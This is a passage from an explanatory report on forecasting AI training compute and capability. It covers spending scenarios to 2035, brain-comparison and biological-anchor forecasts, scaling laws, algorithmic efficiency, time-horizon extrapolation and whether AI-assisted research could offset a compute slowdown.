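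Faster economic growth would only partly offset the slowdown. If the world economy grew by 30 percent a year, about ten times its usual rate, and AI's share of spending stayed constant, computing power would grow 1.3 × 1.49, or 1.9× a year. Sustaining 4× annual growth at a constant share would require the economy to grow 2.7× a year. Revenue can therefore delay the slowdown, perhaps by years, but preventing it would take an unprecedented economic transformation.

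### Pauses, and chips that run models

Extending a trend line assumes that developers will train models as soon as they can afford to. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons that growth could depart from the trend, along with shortages of chips or energy and the automation of AI research.

Developers can also choose to delay training runs. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold in August 2026 and restarted it on the 28th.

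A single pause delays later runs by at most its own length. On the 5× line, a delay of two weeks lowers compute at a given date by 6 percent, and a delay of six months lowers it by a factor of 2.2. Both reductions are small compared with the uncertainty about the growth rate. Repeated pauses, or a legal limit on the size of runs, would matter much more because they would lower the growth rate. Pauses are unlikely to be independent, since one serious incident could lead several companies or a government to act at once.

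Running finished models competes with training for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that AI power is split roughly equally among training, experiments and running models. If a developer's computing power grows 4× a year but the share it uses for training falls from a third to a sixth over two years, its training compute grows only 2.8× a year.

The share of computing power used for training may not fall. Models may become efficient enough that developers need fewer chips to run them. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, by Epoch AI's estimate, while computing power grew only 2.6×. But if demand for tokens grows 10× a year, even 4.6× growth in capacity won't be enough. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, so each hour of training costs a developer more in lost sales.

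### Three scenarios

Given the hardware under construction, training compute is unlikely to follow the 1.5× line over the next few years. Colossus 2 is already large enough for the training run that line projects for 2030. In a more useful set of scenarios, training compute grows 4× a year until mid-2028, while the leading developers still have headroom, and the scenarios differ only after that. They assume that these developers use their new hardware for larger runs.

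| After mid-2028 | Growth in total AI spending | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Largest run in 2035 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transforms the economy, and compute keeps growing 4× a year | 2.7× a year | 5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³² |
| AI pays its way, and compute grows about 2× a year | 1.3× a year | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Spending levels off, and growth falls gradually to 1.5× a year | none | 9 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁹ |

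These scenarios correspond roughly to three futures that MIT FutureTech describes: transformative AI arrives after a few more orders of magnitude of scaling, investment slows to match the pace of its returns, or progress waits for better hardware. In the third scenario, growth falls gradually because the chips bought in earlier years keep running. Even with flat spending, the world's stock would grow about 1.9× in the first year and 1.7× in the second.

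The compute used in the largest training run of 2030 would do little to show which of the last two scenarios is right, because they differ by less than a factor of two in that year. Even a good estimate of one model's compute can be off by that much, and developers may not disclose enough to make a good estimate.

Total capital spending on AI chips and data centres in 2028 would distinguish the three scenarios. It would be nearly three times the 2027 level in the first, about a third higher in the second and unchanged in the third. The largest buyers are public companies that report their spending every quarter. Because a large site takes about two years to build, the 2028 figures will give an early indication of the training runs possible in 2030.

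## Turning a compute projection into a forecast of AI capability

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, which looks feasible by 2030, would be 200 times as large as Grok 4's. We can't tell from its size alone what the resulting model could do. Forecasters have tried to estimate this by comparing computers with the human brain, by fitting formulas to how models improve with compute, and by extrapolating from measurements of what AI systems can already do.

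### Hardware to match a brain

The best-known brain comparison is Moravec's. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals about edges and movement, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
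3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴.

This gives each neuron only about 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but enough for an efficient program that reproduces what thousands of neurons do together.

As a check, Moravec noted that the chess computer Deep Blue had a thirtieth of this power and played about as well as the world champion. That is consistent with his estimate if a champion can apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But the check is weak because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction.

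The estimate had already risen a hundredfold by then. The table follows *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) and adds the figures from *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, a 2001 essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

| Forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | in about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
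| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec, late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | about 2030, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2023, for $1,000 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, with a peak of about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s using 16-bit numbers. That is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per $1,000, several years earlier than Moravec forecast. The comparison favors him, though, because the card reaches this peak in only one kind of arithmetic, while his forecast was for general-purpose instructions. By the same measure, Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic by a factor of about 200.

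A computer with such a card still can't do everything a person can. Moravec expected programs to improve as researchers got faster machines, and the history of robot vision supported this. Programs could follow a white line at 1 million instructions per second, and a road at 100 million. But the forecast covers only the computing power needed to run a brain-like program, not to train it. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain does about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years. GPT-3's training took three times as many, and Grok 4's took about 5,000 times as many.

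### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the brain comparison to training. Cotra's draft report asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, as AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) explains. The calculation works like this:

1. Estimate how much training compute such a system would need with the methods of 2020, as a range of possibilities.
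2. Reduce the requirement each year as methods improve.
3. Estimate the largest affordable training run each year from spending and the price of computing.
4. Read off the probability that the affordable run is large enough.

The first step uses several biological "anchors". According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90 percent of the probability over them and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all were far too low.

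| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network whose training examples last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples that last hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples that last weeks to years | 15% |
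| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since they first evolved | 10% |

The horizon is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For the neural network anchors, the requirement is roughly:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

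Cotra's central values were about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and 22 trillion examples. With these values, training takes 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if each example lasts one second, 8 × 10³² if each lasts an hour, and 7 × 10³⁶ if each lasts a year.

The evolution anchor is larger still. Multiplying about 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the nervous systems alive at a given time by 10¹⁶ seconds gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 10⁴⁵, which seems to be a mistake.

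The report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post.

Two years later, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the median to about 2040, with a 15 percent probability by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050. The main reason was that Cotra no longer required a system that could do almost any job a remote worker can, and now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest. Software work also seemed learnable from short examples, which need much less compute.

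Under the new numbers, the probability of transformative AI rises by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only 1 point a year in the 2040s. Some readers found the slowdown too sharp. Cotra answered that the probability per year is high while spending on training rises quickly, and that spending couldn't keep rising that fast if transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s.

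### Do the anchors constrain anything?

The sharpest criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the arrival date of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability) depends on the available computing power, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. We can chart the available computing power, but we know almost nothing about how much a builder would need at each level of knowledge.

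Yudkowsky thinks comparing the computation of brains and computers is as uninformative for forecasting AGI as comparing their power use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. He thinks the computation comparison seems more reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if none of them is related to the answer. Researchers will also look for methods that need less compute, so an estimate of the compute required based on today's method is likely to be too high.

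Cotra partly anticipates this last point in her report. If an expensive method would work and becomes affordable in some year, somebody will probably have succeeded by then, with that method or a cheaper one. On this reading, the anchors give a rough upper limit on the date. The argument holds only if the expensive method works, which Yudkowsky doubted. He expected a scaled-up GPT to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4.

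Language models have gone well past GPT-4, which counts against that prediction, although reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for part of the improvement. Yudkowsky's point about changing methods has held up better. He used mixture-of-experts models as an example of how a new technique could make training cheaper. He doubted that this particular technique would succeed, but many leading developers now use it. Astral Codex Ten argues that no development up to 2026 amounts to the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected, and that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) has tracked progress well.

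According to the retrospective, the forecast date was too late mostly because Cotra underestimated how quickly methods would improve. Cotra's model had effective compute growing 3.6× a year, but measurements for 2020–2025 put it at 10.7×, with compute growing 3.6× a year and methods improving 3.0×. Cotra had assumed that methods would improve by only about 30 percent a year. That estimate came mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7× a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at a task that no system can yet do.

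An error in the growth rate changes a forecast far more than an error in the estimated compute requirement. If compute grows 3.6× a year, a requirement that is a thousand times too high delays the forecast by 5.4 years. Using a growth rate of 3.6× instead of 10.7× nearly doubles the time needed to reach any requirement, which adds about 15 years to a forecast that should have been 17 years ahead.

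The 2030 forecast based on corrected growth rates comes from a later model by Tom Davidson, which includes AI systems speeding up AI research and originally gave 2043. If we shorten the waiting time in proportion to the faster growth, Davidson's 2043 becomes about 2032, while Cotra's 2052 becomes about 2037. This calculation is rough because growth isn't constant in either model. Still, at least part of the move to 2030 seems to depend on AI-assisted research.

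### From compute to loss

Scaling laws are based on experiments with neural networks instead of comparisons with the brain. They predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for the Chinchilla study of 2022 and fitted this formula:

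loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. Epoch AI reanalyzed the same experiments in 2024 and got somewhat different constants, so these values are best treated as approximate.

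Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. If a developer had 1,000 times as much compute and made both the model and the dataset about 32 times as large, the loss would fall to 1.78. The part of the loss that scaling can reduce would fall by almost two-thirds, but the typical probability the model gives the correct next token would rise only from 14 to 17 percent.

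Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the larger model can write a working program. There are several reasons for this:

- The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy or unimportant. The few that decide whether a proof is correct hardly affect it.
- Long tasks magnify small differences. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps in a row 37 percent of the time, while one with 99.9 percent reliability succeeds 90 percent of the time.
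- The formula describes learning to predict a fixed body of text. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning or the time a model spends reasoning before it answers.

Hoffmann's result also shows that scaling laws are awkward to combine with a brain anchor. Cotra's report had assumed that the data needed grows as N^0.8, so a network 1,000 times as large needs 250 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow about in proportion to N, so the same network needs about 1,000 times the data. This raises the compute required and delays the date for a forecaster who is sure that AGI needs a brain-sized network, but it brings the date forward for one who thinks AGI needs a certain loss, because developers now know how to reach that loss with less compute.

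### How fast do methods improve?

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on what researchers hold fixed.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 assumption for transformative AI | 1.3–1.4× |
| Matching AlexNet at image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Reaching a given loss in language models (Epoch AI, 2024) | about 3× |
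| Completing longer software tasks (Whitfill and colleagues) | 3.5× |
| Matching older models' benchmark scores, highest estimates | about 60× |

The estimate of 3.5× a year comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The estimate includes improvements in the later stages of training, which a loss-based measure leaves out, but its 95 percent interval runs from 1.9× to 37× a year.

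Estimates near 60× measure how much less compute a new model needs to match a score that an older one has already achieved. Developers of small models can train on text written by larger ones and concentrate on the skills that benchmarks test, so catching up can take much less compute than getting ahead. 60× is therefore a poor guide to the largest models. The AlexNet figure is probably too low for the largest models, because image recognition at that level had become an easy problem with little room for improvement.

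With any of these rates, the time to gain a factor of 1,000 in effective compute is:

years = ln 1,000 / ln(growth in compute × growth in efficiency)

If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year and a 1,000-fold gain takes 2.6 years. If compute growth slows to 1.5× a year, as it would if spending levelled off, effective compute still grows 4.5× a year and the same gain takes 4.6 years. If efficiency grew 60× a year, the slowdown would lengthen the time only from 1.2 years to 1.5.

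### Better methods may need more compute

These calculations treat improvements in methods as if they arrived by themselves. Researchers find them largely by running experiments, and experiments use the same chips as training. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ shows how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, so in the long run:

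growth in efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in compute for experiments

If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, that of efficiency eventually halves too. In the example, compute growth falls from 5× to 1.5× a year, which cuts its logarithmic rate to a quarter, so efficiency growth would slow from 3× to 1.3× a year. A 1,000-fold gain in effective compute would then take ten years, instead of the 4.6 it would take if efficiency kept growing 3× a year.

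### Extending measured ability

The third approach extrapolates a direct measure of performance instead of loss. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill and colleagues used tax filings and Epoch AI's data to reconstruct OpenAI's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025. They found that compute and the horizon both grew exponentially. In their model, this implies a power law, in which each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

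To test whether more compute causes longer horizons, since the two could rise together without a causal link, the paper compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each developer used nearly the same training methods across its family. When horizon was plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, the results formed roughly straight lines with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude. The lines flattened somewhat at the top. Meta had trained all the Llama models on the same amount of text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues used Hoffmann's formula to correct for this, a single slope explained 95 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, up from 91 percent.

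The estimated exponent is 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long, and 1,000 times the compute gives one 23 times as long. This is useful evidence about training compute, but it comes from only two families. Methods stay the same within each family, so the evidence also can't show whether better methods depend on experiments.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, can be linked to compute in a similar way. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures, assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. It puts the best models at 161 points and current growth at 15 points a year. If effective compute is growing 15× a year, a tenfold increase adds about 13 points. The table applies both relationships to the earlier example.

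| Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | 1,000-fold gain in effective compute | Horizon doubles every | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 2.6 years | 7 months | 15 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.6 years | 12 months | 8 |
| 1.5× | 1.3× | 10 years | 27 months | 4 |

The first row matches the observed trends mostly because those trends were inputs to the calculation. The other rows show how much the forecast depends on whether methods keep improving when compute growth slows.

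Whitfill and colleagues made their own forecast from OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in September 2025. Under those plans, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would reach 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80 percent reliability seven years later than on the old trend.

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer still. AI would reach the milestone of completing one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability seven years late, compared with two years in the main forecast.

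Predicting when AI can do a particular job takes more than a forecast of the horizon. AI Futures notes that nobody knows what horizon AI would need to fully automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Real projects are also harder than test tasks of the same length because they involve unclear goals and other people.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

AI capability has tracked training compute less closely since 2024. As described earlier, OpenAI apparently trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the better model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats this as some evidence that OpenAI expected larger gains from extra reinforcement learning than from extra pre-training.

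Models can also do better by using more computation when they answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts, and a program can check the answers. Ten attempts will include at least one correct solution 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), with no additional training but ten times as much computation to answer. If nobody can check the answers, the extra attempts help much less, since the user doesn't know which one to trust.

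These changes show up in the time horizons. Astral Codex Ten notes that the horizons began growing faster around 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. Redwood Research used a doubling time of 170 days in 2025, compared with seven months for the longer trend. Growth in the compute of known training runs didn't speed up then, so a forecast based only on that compute would have missed the faster growth in time horizons.

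This is less of a problem for Whitfill and colleagues, who count all the compute a company uses for research and training. But part of the gain probably came from catching up on reinforcement learning, which had been neglected, and that part can't continue at the same pace once reinforcement learning takes up much of a training run.

### Could AI research make up for slower compute?

People who expect a slowdown think that compute for experiments is the main limit on AI research. If they are right, thousands of AI systems doing research without rest would mostly be waiting for chips to become available. Whitfill and colleagues assume this limit in their main model, and say that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research also expected compute to grow more slowly from around 2029.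 If the trend in that post held, AI systems would by then complete one-month tasks with 80 percent reliability.

Others expect AI systems to speed up research enough to offset the slowdown, at least for a while. The same Redwood Research post said that research could accelerate substantially at about the one-month mark. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) changed its forecast for 2026 from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to considerably faster progress, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research.

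AI Futures forecasts an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its preferred method extends the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, puts the present speed-up at 2×, expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and guesses that an automated coder corresponds to 20×. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

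log₂ 19 × 5 months = 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives about May 2028. The present speed-up is the least reliable number in the calculation. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4× in an April 2026 survey, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found 1.04× to 1.2×, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04× would move the date to about April 2030.

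Two other methods, based on revenue and time horizons, gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He takes some confidence from this, although one person chose the inputs for all three. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, got a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the group's model and lowered it to 60 percent to allow for unknown problems.

These dates don't directly contradict the forecast of one-month tasks in 2033. An automated coder could arrive before compute growth slows in 2028, in which case the slowdown would mainly affect later progress. The disagreement is about how far extra research labour can replace extra experiments.

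An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues lets us put a number on this. It uses an estimate for OpenAI in which labour contributes about two-thirds of the research input and experiments a third. In logarithmic rates:

growth in effective compute = 1.31 × growth in compute + 0.64 × growth in labour

OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6× a year. If that continues while compute growth slows from 5× to 1.5× a year, effective compute would grow at about a third of its earlier rate. To prevent any slowdown in effective compute growth, research labour, including the work of AI systems, would have to grow about 19× a year. If compute growth slowed only to 2× a year, labour growth of 11× a year would be enough.

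Kokotajlo's numbers imply that the speed-up in coding will grow about threefold in the first year and almost fivefold in the second. With staff growth, coding labour would grow five- to sevenfold each year, which would offset much of a mild slowdown but not a severe one. Coding is only part of research, so total research labour would probably grow more slowly at first. The formula could also overestimate progress, because it lets labour substitute for experiments without limit, while in practice a researcher with no chips learns very little. Or it could underestimate progress, because AI researchers might design much more informative experiments, which would make each chip more useful.

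For its dates, the AI Futures group assumes that companies move as fast as technically possible, with no pauses or government limits. The group now also simulates the leading company's training runs, because a better method helps only after someone has trained a model with it. With this change, it predicts somewhat slower progress after the automated coder arrives.
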